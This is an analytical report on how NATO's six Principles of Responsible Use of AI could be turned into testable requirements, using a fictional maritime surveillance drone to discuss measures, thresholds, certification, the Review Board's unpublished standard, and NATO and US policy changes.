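# Turning NATO's Principles of Responsible Use of AI into testable requirements

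## NATO's six principles and what makes a requirement testable

NATO's Principles of Responsible Use are six commitments about how the alliance and its 32 member states, called Allies, develop and use AI in defence. The six are lawfulness; responsibility and accountability; explainability and traceability; reliability; governability; and bias mitigation. They belong to NATO's first AI strategy, which defence ministers agreed on 21 October 2021 (NATO, 2021). The strategy was not public when the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reviewed it soon afterwards, and the public wording of the principles comes from an official summary. There, NATO traces the principles to "Allied approaches" and to work in international forums, and notes that some Allies already had national principles.

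NATO kept the same six principles in its revised AI strategy of July 2024, and its *Innovation and technology* page still listed them on 30 November 2026. In 2021 Allies committed to AI "in accordance with" the principles. The Alliance Digital Strategy of January 2026 promotes wider and faster use of AI "with consideration for" them (NATO, 2026). The newer wording is weaker, which matters to anyone drafting a contract, though one phrase is thin evidence that NATO's position has changed.

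The commitment covers every type of AI application that Allies and NATO develop or consider deploying, throughout its life cycle. NATO describes the principles as a baseline for Allies, and the summary sets no penalty for falling short. NATO asks more of the NATO Enterprise, which consists of its own headquarters, commands and agencies. In October 2022, it set up the Data and AI Review Board to put the principles into practice. It expected the Enterprise to comply with the board's future certification standard but let Allies choose whether to adopt the board's tools (NATO, 2022).

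NATO says the principles "do not affect or supersede" existing national and international legal obligations. In the summary of its 2022 plan for autonomous systems, NATO applies the six principles to systems that run on AI and separately affirms that international humanitarian law applies in full to all weapons. Meeting every requirement derived from the principles does not by itself fulfil any legal duty.

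The lawfulness principle commits Allies to follow national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where they apply, and compliance is mostly for lawyers to judge. The responsibility and accountability principle calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and for clear human responsibility. An assessor can at least check that a named person holds that responsibility. Under the bias mitigation principle, Allies promise "proactive steps" to minimise unintended bias in development, use and data sets, but do not state what result those steps must achieve.

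### What a testable requirement contains

A **testable requirement** specifies a property, the conditions in which it must hold, a measure, a threshold, and a test that the system can fail. Suppose a NATO command wants an unarmed surveillance system to watch a busy strait. A drone carries a camera, a detector trained on example images marks the vessels in view, and an operator ashore decides how to respond. The system and its numbers are fictional. One requirement might read: in daylight, with waves no higher than 2.5 metres, the detector shall mark at least 95 per cent of vessels longer than 10 metres within 5 kilometres of the camera, measured on 2,000 recorded vessel passages that the developer has not seen. The detector fails if it marks fewer than 1,900 of them. Daylight, wave height and distance are part of the system's **operating conditions**, the explicit range of inputs, environments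 and tasks for which someone has approved it.

Systems engineers keep lists of words that make a requirement hard to test. The *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), warns against "appropriate", "adequate" and "sufficient", and asks for explicit conditions and measurable targets. The checklist in NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement* lists "appropriate", "safe", "robust" and "minimize" as unverifiable, along with words that end in "-ly". Several of these words appear in NATO's six principles.

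NASA also reserves "shall" for requirements and "will" for facts or declarations of purpose. NATO's principles use "will" throughout, except for one "shall" in the principle on human responsibility. NATO doesn't follow NASA's drafting conventions, so the choice has no legal significance, but the distinction fits because NATO calls the principles "foundational" to more detailed best practices still to come. A text that 30 governments had to agree on in 2021, and that covers spare-parts forecasters as well as drones, could hardly have specified a detection rate. The gaps are reasonable, but someone still has to fill them before a tester can start work.

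### Three principles, clause by clause

The explainability and traceability principle requires applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", but it doesn't specify who has to understand the application or what they have to understand about it. The operator watching the strait needs to know within seconds whether to trust a mark on the screen. An investigator working weeks after the detector missed a vessel needs the original image, the detector version and the settings in force that day. These needs involve different properties of the system, so each requires its own test.

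The clause also includes "review methodologies, sources, and procedures", and mechanisms for verification, assessment and validation at NATO or national level. An assessor can check whether a written procedure exists. But this checks the organisation, and a project could have all the required procedures for a detector that nobody understands. The word "traceability" appears only in the principle's title, and the text does not specify what must be traceable, or to what.

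The reliability principle begins with a more testable requirement, that applications have "explicit, well-defined use cases". A tester can check that a use case is explicit by finding the document that states it, but there is no such test for "well-defined". "Maritime surveillance" and "marking vessels longer than 10 metres, by day, in this strait" are both use cases, but a tester can work out which images to collect only from the second. The principle also makes the application's safety, security and robustness "subject to testing and assurance within those use cases" over its entire life cycle. Tests must therefore match the stated use and continue after delivery, so a retrained detector needs new evidence.

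The reliability clause doesn't specify a measure for any of the three qualities, a threshold, or an interval between tests. A detector that failed every test would still meet the literal requirement to be subject to testing. NATO adds "established NATO and/or national certification procedures", which help only where they exist for AI.

Governability requires that people develop and use applications according to their intended functions, and that the applications allow for three things. The third is the ability to take steps "such as disengagement or deactivation" when a system shows unintended behaviour. Of everything in the six principles, this is the closest to a bench test, in which an operator sends the stop command and someone times the response. But the principle doesn't specify a time limit, the conditions under which the command must work (such as a lost radio link), or the state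 in which the system should end up. A drone that cut its engine at 300 metres would count as deactivated, even though it could then crash. The words "such as" also make deactivation only an example, so a project could argue that some other step is enough.

The ability "to detect and avoid unintended consequences" is a function with no stated measure of performance. A tester would need a written description of the intended behaviour, rates for missed problems and false alarms, and a statement of whether the operator or the software does the detecting. If "avoid" means avoiding every unintended consequence, the requirement is impossible to meet, which is why INCOSE advises against absolutes such as 100 per cent reliability.

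"Appropriate human-machine interaction" is the phrase most open to interpretation. NASA's checklist treats sentences that begin "the operator shall" as descriptions of operations, which do not belong among the requirements for a product. On that advice, the system specification should state what the screen must show the operator and how quickly, and the training plan should cover what the operator must know before taking a shift.

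### The words for checking and approving

In its summary NATO uses the words verification, validation and certification without defining them, and different professions use them differently.

**Verification** checks that a system meets its stated requirements, for example by running the detector on the 2,000 recorded passages. **Validation** checks that those requirements were the right ones for the intended use. If the smugglers in the strait favour seven-metre inflatables, the detector can pass verification and still be useless to its buyers, which a trial in the strait with real operators should reveal. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* makes much the same distinction, relating verification to the "shall" statements and validation to the intended purpose in the intended environment. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary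 for testing and certification, instead applies the terms to claims, with verification suited to claims about what has already happened and validation to claims about an intended future use. Anyone writing a contract that cites both documents should state which sense applies.

A **process standard** sets out what developers and owners must do. For the surveillance system, it might require a second person to check the labels on the training images and sign a record of the check. A **product standard** sets properties that the finished system must demonstrably have, such as the 95 per cent detection rate. NASA similarly separates personnel requirements, where a responsible party must perform a task, from product requirements, where the product must do something, and warns in its checklist against mixing them. A team can meet one kind of standard and fail the other. For example, it may check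 every label carefully and still produce a detector that finds only 80 per cent of vessels. NATO has said that the Review Board's certification standard will be a process standard, so it is unclear what compliance would show about a trained model.

In a **self-assessment**, a project's team judges, usually with a questionnaire, whether the project follows the principles. For example, the leader of the surveillance project ticks "yes" beside "Have you defined the use case?" ISO/IEC calls this first-party assessment, even if the team hires an outside consultant, as long as the team controls the work.

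**Certification** is a formal statement by an assessor that a system or organisation meets a standard. For example, an independent laboratory might state in writing that version 3 of the detector meets the product standard. ISO/IEC uses the word only for statements by third parties, who are independent of the supplier and have no interest in the product as users. A navy that tests a system it means to buy is a second party under that definition, and the ISO/IEC vocabulary has no term for the statement a second party issues. Second parties probably do much of the national certification in defence, so the broader meaning is more useful for reading NATO's text.

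**Accreditation**, in the defence sense, is a designated authority's formal approval of a system for use in a given environment. A security authority might approve the surveillance system for one headquarters' classified network for twelve months. (In ISO/IEC usage, accreditation is a judgement of the assessors' competence, not of a system.) The defence usage is old. NCSC's *Introduction to Certification and Accreditation Concepts* (1994), a United States government guide, defines certification as the technical analysis of how far a system meets its security requirements, and accreditation as management's acceptance of responsibility for operating it at a given level of risk. An authority may therefore accept the risk and accredit a system even if the analysts found that it falls short of its requirements.

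NATO already runs a procedure of this kind for security. Its *Primary Directive on CIS Security* (2024) calls for the accreditation of communication and information systems that handle NATO's classified information, and an older directive provided for a "Limited Approval to Operate", tied to a stated environment and a limited period. Such an approval concerns the protection of the system and its information, not how many vessels the detector misses.

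### Why no line of code answers to a requirement

A **learned component** is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that programmers wrote. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), a literature review, compares the two approaches on a toy task, computing the sine of an angle. A programmer can write the sine as x − x³/6 + x⁵/120, with x in radians, and a standard result in calculus guarantees an error below 0.005 for every angle from zero to 90 degrees. A reviewer can check the reason for each term.

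The other route starts with a table of angles and their sines. A training program takes a network of arbitrary numbers, called weights, compares the network's output with the table, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. The trained network may be just as accurate as the formula for the angles in the table. But no single weight has to correspond to a term in the formula, and a good fit to the table doesn't guarantee accuracy for angles between its entries or outside its range.

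The vessel detector is the same kind of object on a larger scale, with millions of weights and with pixels instead of angles. Its ordinary code reads an image and combines the pixels with the weights, and the same code would detect cats if someone loaded a different file of weights. The weights make the component a vessel detector, and they also make it miss a grey hull in haze. Training adjusted them together, and nobody wrote them to satisfy a particular requirement.

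*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) explains that the software standard for aircraft requires traces in both directions between requirements and code, so that engineers can justify each line. A reviewer can use these traces to find a requirement that nobody implemented or a line that no requirement calls for. The survey concludes that a trained algorithm cannot be traced in this way, so engineers cannot use traces to show that the implementation is complete.

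*Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) illustrates the difficulty with a car that must stop for pedestrians. Should that requirement be traced to specific parts of the neural network, or to the million pictures of people crossing roads on which the network trained? Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) describe an earlier problem in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*. Where an application needs a neural network, engineers typically cannot break its requirements down into low-level ones. The command, for example, would want a trained detector because nobody can specify in pixels what a vessel looks like. Aravantinos and Diehl propose other traces to replace the classical ones.

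Those replacements support a weaker conclusion. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), engineers can trace a requirement to training data, learning parameters and test cases, but typically not to the elements of the model that handle it. Linking "vessels longer than 10 metres" to the 2,000 recorded passages lets a reviewer see how the detector handled those passages, but doesn't prove that it meets the requirement in general. Engineers can add test cases or specify in the requirement which vessels the detector can and cannot find. The second option gives firmer assurance, but the system may be less useful.

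## What NATO's review board was asked to produce and what it has published

NATO left the Review Board to fill the gaps in its principles. In the public summary of the board's founding text, from October 2022, NATO describes the board as a forum for Allies and the focal point for governing AI responsibly. The board has to translate the principles into "user-friendly" standards and best practices. It also has to build trust with the public, innovators and military users, and give Allies and the NATO Enterprise a place to exchange views.

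Each member nation nominates one person, which makes 32 nominees at full strength. They can come from government, universities, companies or civil society, and their fields can range from computer science to philosophy. The board produces tools and advice, and nothing in the summary gives it power to test a system, inspect a project or stop one.

The board's main product is a certification standard for responsible AI. NATO decided before the board first met that this "will be a process standard". The team behind the surveillance system would therefore not have to reach a 95 per cent detection rate, or any other rate, unless the prescribed process required it to set and meet one.

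The duties depend on who owns the project. Within the NATO Enterprise, project owners and the leads of AI use cases "periodically" complete self-assessments. In the summary, NATO doesn't say how often they must do this or name anyone to check the answers. The Enterprise must also comply with the certification standard "once issued", so it has nothing to comply with until a standard exists. If a NATO command buys the surveillance system, it will have to meet the standard, but a national navy that buys an identical system will not.

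NATO also told the board not to "raise unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance", but it doesn't define "unnecessary". A nominee who wanted compulsory testing by an independent laboratory would presumably have to show that the benefit justified the delay. There is slight support for that case in the same paragraph, because NATO expects the board's work to produce more reliable and safer systems.

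### The public record since 2023

The board met for the first time on 7 February 2023 and started work on the standard, which NATO (2023) expected to complete by the end of that year. The standard would cover data projects as well as AI, include quality controls, and serve "industries and institutions across the Alliance", a much wider group than the Enterprise. It would turn the principles into "concrete checks and balances", notably for governability, traceability and reliability. It also had to suit fields as different as cyber defence, climate change and imagery analysis, where NATO was then piloting AI.

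On 23 May 2024, nearly five months after the deadline, a NATO adviser gave a public presentation titled *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024). Nguyen listed standards, assessments, toolkits and best practices as things the board was there to produce, but mentioned no finished standard. Her slides are only weak evidence that none had been finished, since a speaker can leave things out. She did list among the main challenges that technology was outpacing the development of rules and standards. She also noted that AI was "still a black box", which affects whether decision-makers trust it.

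Two months later, Allied leaders endorsed the revised AI strategy. In it, NATO sets the goal of "a growing range" of standards, assessment templates and review processes. The word "growing" may mean some already existed, but the strategy identifies none and does not mention the Review Board.

In its revised strategy, NATO also wants the main elements of an Alliance-wide landscape for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which would use test centres affiliated with DIANA, its accelerator for defence start-ups. According to NATO, DIANA's network had grown to 182 test centres in 28 Allied countries by March 2024. The strategy requires Allied testing facilities to be able to determine whether an application "can be used safely and in accordance with" the principles. A process standard alone doesn't equip anyone to make that judgement about a finished system. A test centre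 could measure how many vessels the detector misses, but it would have no NATO figure to compare the result with.

NATO seems to have been at an early stage in its work on AI testing and certification in 2024. It wrote that it needed to better understand which testers, laboratories and certification bodies were available, and how mature they were, before it developed a "baseline recommendation" of best practices.

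The next sign of progress came in August 2025, when NATO approved the public version of its Data Quality Framework. The framework offers advice on data for machine learning in support of "the ongoing work for responsible AI toolkits and standards", so NATO still described that work as unfinished 20 months after the deadline.

The most recent source is NATO's innovation page, updated on 30 November 2026. According to its timeline, the board began developing the standard in February 2023. NATO lists more than 20 later milestones there, including a quantum roadmap and a catalogue of new products, but not the completion of the standard. The page still describes the board as the focal point for responsible AI, so NATO has not formally abandoned the effort.

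Web and news searches up to early December 2026 found no public text of the standard. NATO may have issued one internally, as it did at first with the 2021 strategy. It may also have made the work part of other tools, or the work may have stalled. The public record doesn't show which. In any of these cases, a contract clause that requires "NATO responsible AI certification" refers to a document that the supplier can't look up. The buyer could ask its country's nominee on the board whether a restricted version exists.

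### An investor that applies the principles without the standard

The NATO Innovation Fund, a one-billion-euro venture capital fund backed by 24 Allies, already uses the principles to make decisions. Its *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy* (2026) sets out five criteria for judging responsible use. Assessors consider how the investment fits the fund's strategy, whether the technology could solve an important security problem, how the company's leaders govern it, and what harm the technology might cause. The fifth criterion is NATO's principles, which the fund applies to the company, its business strategy and its technology. The fund then reviews responsible use every year while it holds the investment.

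This gives the principles some force, since a start-up that falls short could lose funding. But the fund publishes no questions, scores or pass mark for the fifth criterion, and it mostly examines the company. If the maker of the vessel detector applied, the fund's assessors could learn a good deal about how its managers handle safety complaints and still not know how many vessels the detector misses in haze. That is reasonable for an investor, who often has to decide before there is a finished product to test, but a navy would need other evidence.

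The fund's June 2026 strategy repeats the Review Board's 2022 aims almost word for word. It mentions no issued standard, although the fund says it works with NATO to keep its own framework up to date.

### Faster adoption and a different seal of approval

NATO had not made the standard public when its leaders endorsed the Rapid Adoption Action Plan on 25 June 2025. Under the plan, NATO aims to bring new technological products into service within 24 months of identifying a need. It allots three months to market research, and 12 months to testing and integration once a buyer has found a possible solution. These are general targets that can change with a product's maturity. But 12 months would give the surveillance system only one winter of trials in the strait, so a team that wanted approval for year-round use would have little chance to repeat January trials that went badly.

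Allies also agreed to accept more "acquisition and procedural risks". The plan does not extend this to safety risks, and it keeps the principles in force, mentioning them once in the same passage. But a process standard consists of procedures, so a project leader under pressure could easily treat a responsible-AI review as one that the plan encourages people to shorten.

NATO also wants to move away from "requirements-based waterfall approaches", in which the buyer fixes every requirement at the start and checks the product against them at the end. Instead, the buyer would describe a problem, such as small boats crossing the strait unseen, and companies would propose and refine solutions. The buyer could then set a testable requirement later, but would still need one, because someone has to decide how many missed boats are too many before the buyer can call a trial successful.

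NATO's innovation page says the plan will help Allies test new technology "by creating NATO standards of approval that build trust". The plan calls these NATO Innovation Badges and describes them as a "seal of approval" for products that have passed through trials, exercises or test centres. The badges have no formal link to the Review Board's standard. NATO set up five pilot test ranges in six countries to support them.

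The range in Latvia held its first test campaign from 9 to 13 March 2026, at the Sēlija military training area. NATO describes trials of drones and counter-drone systems at a site that allows high-speed interceptor flights and electronic warfare in the open, but doesn't mention the Principles of Responsible Use in that description. According to UK Defence Journal's *NATO races to build counter drone marketplace*, 17 companies took part, four of them from Ukraine. NATO developed the test method with Britain, the Netherlands and Latvia by adapting a European civilian standard for counter-drone systems.

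That May, a senior NATO official told reporters that the badges are an assurance from a trusted party about how a system performs, "not a certification". A badge applies only to the configuration that the range tested, and a significant change requires another test. Officials were still negotiating with Allies over which updates count as significant. The definition matters for systems with a learned component, because a rule that treated new weights as a minor update would let a system keep its badge after the test results had stopped being evidence of how it performs.

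The badge gives a score from one to ten for each use case rather than a pass or fail, UK Defence Journal reports. Observers from other ranges attend the tests so that a score from Latvia means the same as one from Italy. NATO planned to award the first badges in September 2026, but no confirmation had appeared by early December.

On 5 November 2026, NATO did open the marketplace that the badges are meant for. Cazalet (2026) reports in *Procurement in one day* that it offered 16 counter-drone products from five companies, mapped to four scenarios. One scenario is protecting a convoy up to 300 metres long moving at up to 50 kilometres an hour, and another is defending an area up to three kilometres across. A tester can start to design a trial from figures like these, but not from the phrase "well-defined use cases".

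The ranges therefore come closer to product testing than anything the Review Board has made public, but they measure only whether a system stops drones. An interceptor could score nine out of ten and still be impossible for its operator to understand, or slow to stop when commanded. Unless the ranges also test for those properties, a badge will be evidence of little more than meeting part of the reliability principle.

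### American and European policy

The agreement behind the principles may also be weaker than it was in 2021. ICDS (2026), a defence research centre in Estonia, argues that European Allies expected American policy, and AI-enabled weapons bought from the United States, to comply with the shared principles. It says the second Trump administration instead "cast aside many of the concerns" behind NATO's AI strategy because of competition with China. ICDS supports this with two rather different American documents, a Pentagon AI strategy and a presidential memorandum.

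In a strategy memo of 9 January 2026, the US Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, told its commanders that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It listed test, evaluation and certification among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers", and created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The department also wants the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release. The memo's passage on "Responsible AI" covers ideological bias in models and suppliers' limits on lawful military use, but not reliability or explainability.

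The presidential memorandum came later and carries more authority. President Trump signed it on 5 June 2026 (CFR, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also calls for faster adoption, but it requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and orders rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. It gave officials 120 days, until early October, to submit standardised test methods for review, with publication to follow "where appropriate".

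Some of its definitions are more useful to a tester than NATO's principles. The White House defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", so a tester at least knows to find out what the requirement and the conditions are. Its definition of robustness includes performance outside the intended operating conditions, whereas NATO promises to test robustness only within the stated use cases. Under the American definition, robustness tests of the vessel detector would include waves above 2.5 metres. Controllability, the ability to monitor a system and correct it, overlaps with NATO's governability. NATO's explainability and traceability have no equivalent in the list.

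ICDS is therefore right that priorities have changed, but the memorandum doesn't show that Washington has given up on testing. The NATO official who briefed reporters in May called the United States a "very big supporter" of the adoption plan, but European Allies also favor speed. They endorsed the 24-month plan too, and ICDS itself urges them to deploy military AI faster, provided they do so coherently and safely. The disagreement seems to be over which checks to keep as adoption speeds up, and explainability looks more at risk than reliability.

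A European navy that buys an American system can't assume that the supplier followed NATO's principles. If it wants logs that let an investigator reconstruct a missed detection, it should require them in the contract. NATO and European Union requirements may also differ, because each organization is developing its own governance and testing for military AI. GLOBSEC US Foundation's *AI and Allied Defence* warns of "unmanaged decoupling" between the two.

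### For and against a light, voluntary standard

A process standard suits an alliance with such varied projects. No single detection rate or response time could apply to cyber defence, climate analysis and drones, but rules about recording data, naming a responsible person and logging changes could apply to all three. Parts of the principles are themselves about process. For example, an investigator can't find out which version of the vessel detector was running on a given day unless somebody recorded it, however well the detector performs.

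Frequent updates are another reason to certify the supplier's process rather than each version. If the supplier retrained the detector every month, certifying each version would require 12 rounds of testing a year, while a certificate for the process could cover all 12 versions. Small companies, which NATO is trying hardest to attract as suppliers, would find this easier to afford. NATO chose a badge over formal certification for a similar reason. According to UK Defence Journal, a fixed, legally binding standard would be too slow to serve the scheme's purpose.

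Use is voluntary partly because NATO's control is limited. NATO acknowledges in its adoption plan that Allies develop almost all military capabilities nationally. If the Review Board works by consensus, as NATO committees generally do, compulsory thresholds would need the consent of governments that now disagree about how much checking is worthwhile. A mild standard that every government accepts could achieve more than a strict one that is never adopted.

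This last argument would be stronger if the mild standard had been published, but almost three years after the deadline, nobody outside NATO can read it. The badge scheme went from the leaders' endorsement to its first field tests in under nine months, even though it measures how products perform. Its task was easier, because it covers a narrow class of products and could adapt a civilian test standard. Still, its progress suggests that performance tests need not take longer to set up than rules about process.

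The standard also covers only a small share of military AI, because it binds only the Enterprise and Allies develop nearly everything nationally. If a navy's detector finds vessels in the strait and the navy passes their positions to a NATO command, the command would have to follow the standard for its own software but might know nothing about how the navy had tested the detector. NATO founded the board partly to provide a common baseline for interoperable systems, and a voluntary standard won't reliably provide one because each Ally can decline it.

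Self-assessment adds a conflict of interest. The person answering the questionnaire is often responsible for getting the project into service within 24 months and will have to explain any delay. Most will answer honestly, but they will tend to read vague questions in their own favour, and questions that stay close to the wording of the principles will be vague. An outside assessor would help only if the questions had answers that could be shown to be wrong.

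The most serious objection is that a supplier could follow its certified process every month and still release a twelfth version of the detector that finds fewer vessels than the eleventh. A process standard can guard against this if it requires each project to write down a threshold before testing, have someone else run the test, and withhold any version that fails. NATO would not have to choose the threshold, because the surveillance team would set it at 95 per cent or another figure it could defend. Without these requirements, the team could comply by keeping its records in order. NATO's public descriptions of the standard do not establish whether it includes them.

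## How to turn a principle into a requirement, step by step

NATO has not published a procedure for deriving requirements from its principles. The one that follows is a synthesis of methods from defence ministries, industry and research, and a project that follows it earns no NATO approval by doing so. It has seven steps:

1. Fix the use case and the operating conditions.
2. Ask what harm each principle guards against in that use.
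3. State a claim that could turn out to be false.
4. Choose a measure.
5. Set a threshold, and how confident the assessor must be that the system meets it.
6. Name the test, the evidence and the person who answers for the result.
7. Say what happens if the system fails.

Handing developers the principles alone probably achieves little. Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024), in *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices*, cite a 2018 survey of software students and professional developers. It found no statistically significant difference between the answers to questions about sample cases from those who had seen a code of ethics and those who had not.

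### The surveillance system and its operating conditions

The invented surveillance system needs a fuller specification before anyone can write requirements for it. An unarmed drone patrols a stretch of the strait 40 kilometres long and 15 wide, flying 300 metres above the water at 100 kilometres an hour. It carries a colour video camera with a zoom lens, a satellite positioning receiver, and a receiver for the identity signals that larger ships broadcast.

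The detector, the learned component, marks each vessel in the video and classifies it as cargo, fishing, military or other. It then flags the vessel, with a score from 0 to 1, to the operator, an intelligence analyst ashore. When a score is low, the software can turn the camera or take the drone up to three kilometres off its planned route for a closer look, without human approval. A remote pilot is responsible for the flight. Both the pilot and the analyst can end these detours with a stop command.

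The task is to find vessels longer than 10 metres within five kilometres of the camera. The operating conditions are daylight, waves up to 2.5 metres (the top of sea state 4 on the World Meteorological Organization's scale) and visibility of at least five kilometres, which allows light haze but not fog.

Narrow limits keep the drone on the ground for more days, but they need fewer test recordings and support a stronger claim. Wide limits require the team to collect evidence for all the conditions they allow, including hazy January mornings with a high sea. The British Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), takes a similar approach. According to *Implementing Dependable AI in Defence*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, AI must perform reliably within its "operational design domain", and its users must monitor it continuously.

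The use case also covers the system's whole life, which Taddeo and colleagues divide into procurement, design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement. At each stage they ask who is accountable and what could go wrong. They include procurement because a buyer can make a bad choice before any design exists. They list a lack of logs as a risk at retirement, so a navy that replaces its detector should keep the old version's logs.

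### What each principle guards against

A principle can guard against different harms in different uses. In the strait, explainability and traceability guard against an analyst believing a wrong flag or dismissing a correct one, and against an inquiry being unable to find out why. Reliability guards against vessels crossing undetected. Governability guards against a drone that nobody can call back following a wave crest while real vessels pass behind it.

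Taddeo and colleagues find these harms with a method borrowed from constitutional courts. The interpreter works out which values and rights a principle protects, then chooses the reading that protects them in practice. They reject a literal reading because it can defeat the principle's purpose. For example, the drone that cuts its engine in mid-air would satisfy a literal reading of governability.

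The drafters should interpret the principle by its purpose when they write the requirement. The tester should then read the finished requirement literally, because a supplier could fairly object that it can't price a contract on the spirit of a clause.

In the US Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, an online questionnaire with links to software tools, teams record harms as "Statements of Concern" and track them throughout the project. This is worth copying because a reviewer can trace each requirement back to a harm and spot any harm that has no requirement.

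### From a claim to a measure

A claim can be about the detector alone, the whole system, or the system and the analyst together. The detector is the easiest to test because recorded video is enough. But the harm depends on what the analyst does when the detector flags something. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024), a summary of an expert session, calls for more attention to the human component in testing, since people remain accountable for what these systems do. The surveillance project therefore needs claims about both the detector and how the analyst uses it.

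A careful discussion of ethics can end in assertion if it makes no testable claim. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) is a white paper from the German sensor maker HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB. It applies five principles (traceability, proportionality, governability, responsibility and reliability) to three uses: a submarine's lookout, the protection of a military camp, and reconnaissance in an inhabited area.

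For the submarine example, they ran a classifier on a photograph of a whaling ship. Its top score was 28 per cent for "training ship", which they treat as fairly civilian, followed by 20 per cent for "patrol boat". A heat map of the parts of the picture that mattered most showed that the harpoon had raised the military score. In their scenario, an officer sees the heat map, recognises the ship as a fishing boat and dives to avoid a collision.

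The example shows clearly what an explanation is for, and the three uses are far more specific than most writing on military AI ethics. But the paper sets no thresholds and describes no tests. For reliability it lists "adequate false alarm rates", and for governability it states that the system's design "makes it obvious" that the user can override it. The example also relies on a photograph chosen for the purpose. The close scores triggered the warning, so a classifier that gave the whaler a 90 per cent score as a warship would have produced no warning.

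*REBAR* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous systems, breaks each principle into testable attributes, each attribute into behaviours (such as detecting the objects that matter for the task), and each behaviour into "observables" that a tester can record (such as detecting a specific vehicle). For the drone's reliability, the attribute would be finding vessels in the operating conditions, the behaviour would be marking a vessel before it leaves the camera's range, and the observable would be the share of recorded passages with a correct mark.

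Turning a principle into a requirement can leave part of the principle out. For example, the Department of Defense suggests putting governability into practice for an object detector with tools that estimate whether the detector is competent to judge a given image, such as by recognising images unlike those it trained on. The department acknowledges that this addresses only part of the principle. Even an excellent tool of this kind would not ensure that a drone stops when commanded.

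Some principles also have many more ready-made measures than others. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) examined 791 measures from AI ethics research and found that about 90 per cent concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. Only 79 covered the other seven principles, which included responsibility and the avoidance of harm. A team will find plenty of candidate measures for explainability in this research, but will probably have to take its measures of reliability and governability from safety engineering.

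The project needs to limit both the detector's missed vessels and its false flags, because tuning it to miss fewer vessels usually makes it flag more waves. Missed vessels defeat the purpose of the patrol, while false flags tire the analyst and send the drone on unnecessary detours.

Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, warn that purely quantitative measures tend to produce superficial compliance, because people focus on meeting the measure instead of thinking about real harm. Interviews after a trial might reveal, for instance, that analysts had stopped looking at the scores. The team should collect such evidence, but an interview can't decide a pass or fail unless someone has defined beforehand which answers count as failure.

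### Who sets the threshold

The best starting point for a threshold is the harm that missed vessels could cause. If 200 vessels longer than 10 metres cross the patrol area on an average day, a 95 per cent detection rate leaves ten of them unmarked. A command that could tolerate only two would need 99 per cent. If no detector can reach the resulting figure, the team could require the system to beat the present method, such as an analyst watching raw video, though this carries over the old method's weaknesses. It could also require the system to match the best detectors on the market, which a supplier can deliver but which may not be good enough.

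It is harder to settle who should set the metrics and thresholds. Developers know what is achievable, but they have an interest in setting a low threshold. The Department of Defense leaves both decisions to each project, because the project has the domain expertise. Taddeo and colleagues object to this kind of arrangement, which they call "ethics devolution", because the institution passes moral decisions to employees who may lack the expertise or resources to make them. They would have an independent board interpret the principles, with members from the defence institution, technology providers, civil society and organisations such as the Red Cross. The board's independence should stop a project from choosing whichever interpretation suits it.

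Such a board would be slow, and secrecy would limit what its members could see. Blanchard and colleagues concede that the more people take part, the harder it is to involve them meaningfully. As a partial answer, Taddeo and colleagues suggest that the board could issue default requirements for types of system and look at individual cases only above a set level of risk.

Their method also does not produce a test. The sample requirements, which they call hypothetical, include an "effective mitigation strategy" and "robust traceability protocols", but INCOSE's and NASA's drafting advice would both rule out "effective" and "robust". The method leaves verification to each organisation, so it is unclear whether a board of this kind could agree on a number.

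The command that will use the system should probably set the threshold, since it has to answer for the missed vessels. A board could set minimum values where the harm is serious, and the developer could advise on feasibility without having a vote. British practice is partly similar. According to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024), every team that develops or uses AI must assess its ethical risks, and a toolkit uses a risk's likelihood and impact to help determine who must own it.

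Whoever sets the threshold should do so before seeing any results. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) has teams record exact thresholds in a time-stamped file before the analysis starts. They should also record the required confidence there, because a detector with a true detection rate of 94 per cent could by chance mark 1,900 of 2,000 vessels, or 95 per cent.

### When principles conflict

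One supplier might offer a detector that finds 97 per cent of vessels but does not explain its flags, while another offers one that finds 95 per cent and provides a heat map for each flag. NATO has published no ranking of its six principles, so the buyer has to decide whether the higher detection rate or the explanations matter more.

Taddeo and colleagues settle such cases with "conditional precedence", an idea from constitutional law in which the conditions determine which of the two principles prevails. The board can express this as a tolerance, which sets how strictly a given use must meet a requirement. Poor traceability creates the same gap in responsibility in a supply system as in a weapon, but the consequences are much worse with a weapon, so the board would tolerate less of it in the weapon.

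For the strait, the command might decide that detection rate takes priority over explanation as long as the analyst can check a flag by zooming in. If a boarding party could set out in response to a flag that nobody had checked, explanation would take priority. The command should write this rule before it opens the bids, because afterwards it will know which supplier any rule favours.

Rules about which principle takes precedence should apply only after a system meets the minimum for every principle. Otherwise a project could use an excellent detection rate to excuse a stop command that fails one time in ten. A single weighted score for all the principles would allow the same trade-off.

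### Tests, evidence and failure

The requirement should specify which recordings the tester will use, who keeps them from the developer, and who decides what they show. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* uses two reviewers who label each item independently. If their agreement, corrected for chance, falls below a set level, they discuss the differences and label again. Those reviewers judge whether items are safe or risky, but the same check would suit the 2,000 vessel passages, since people can also disagree about a grey shape in haze. The labels, results and detector version then serve as evidence for the assurance case.

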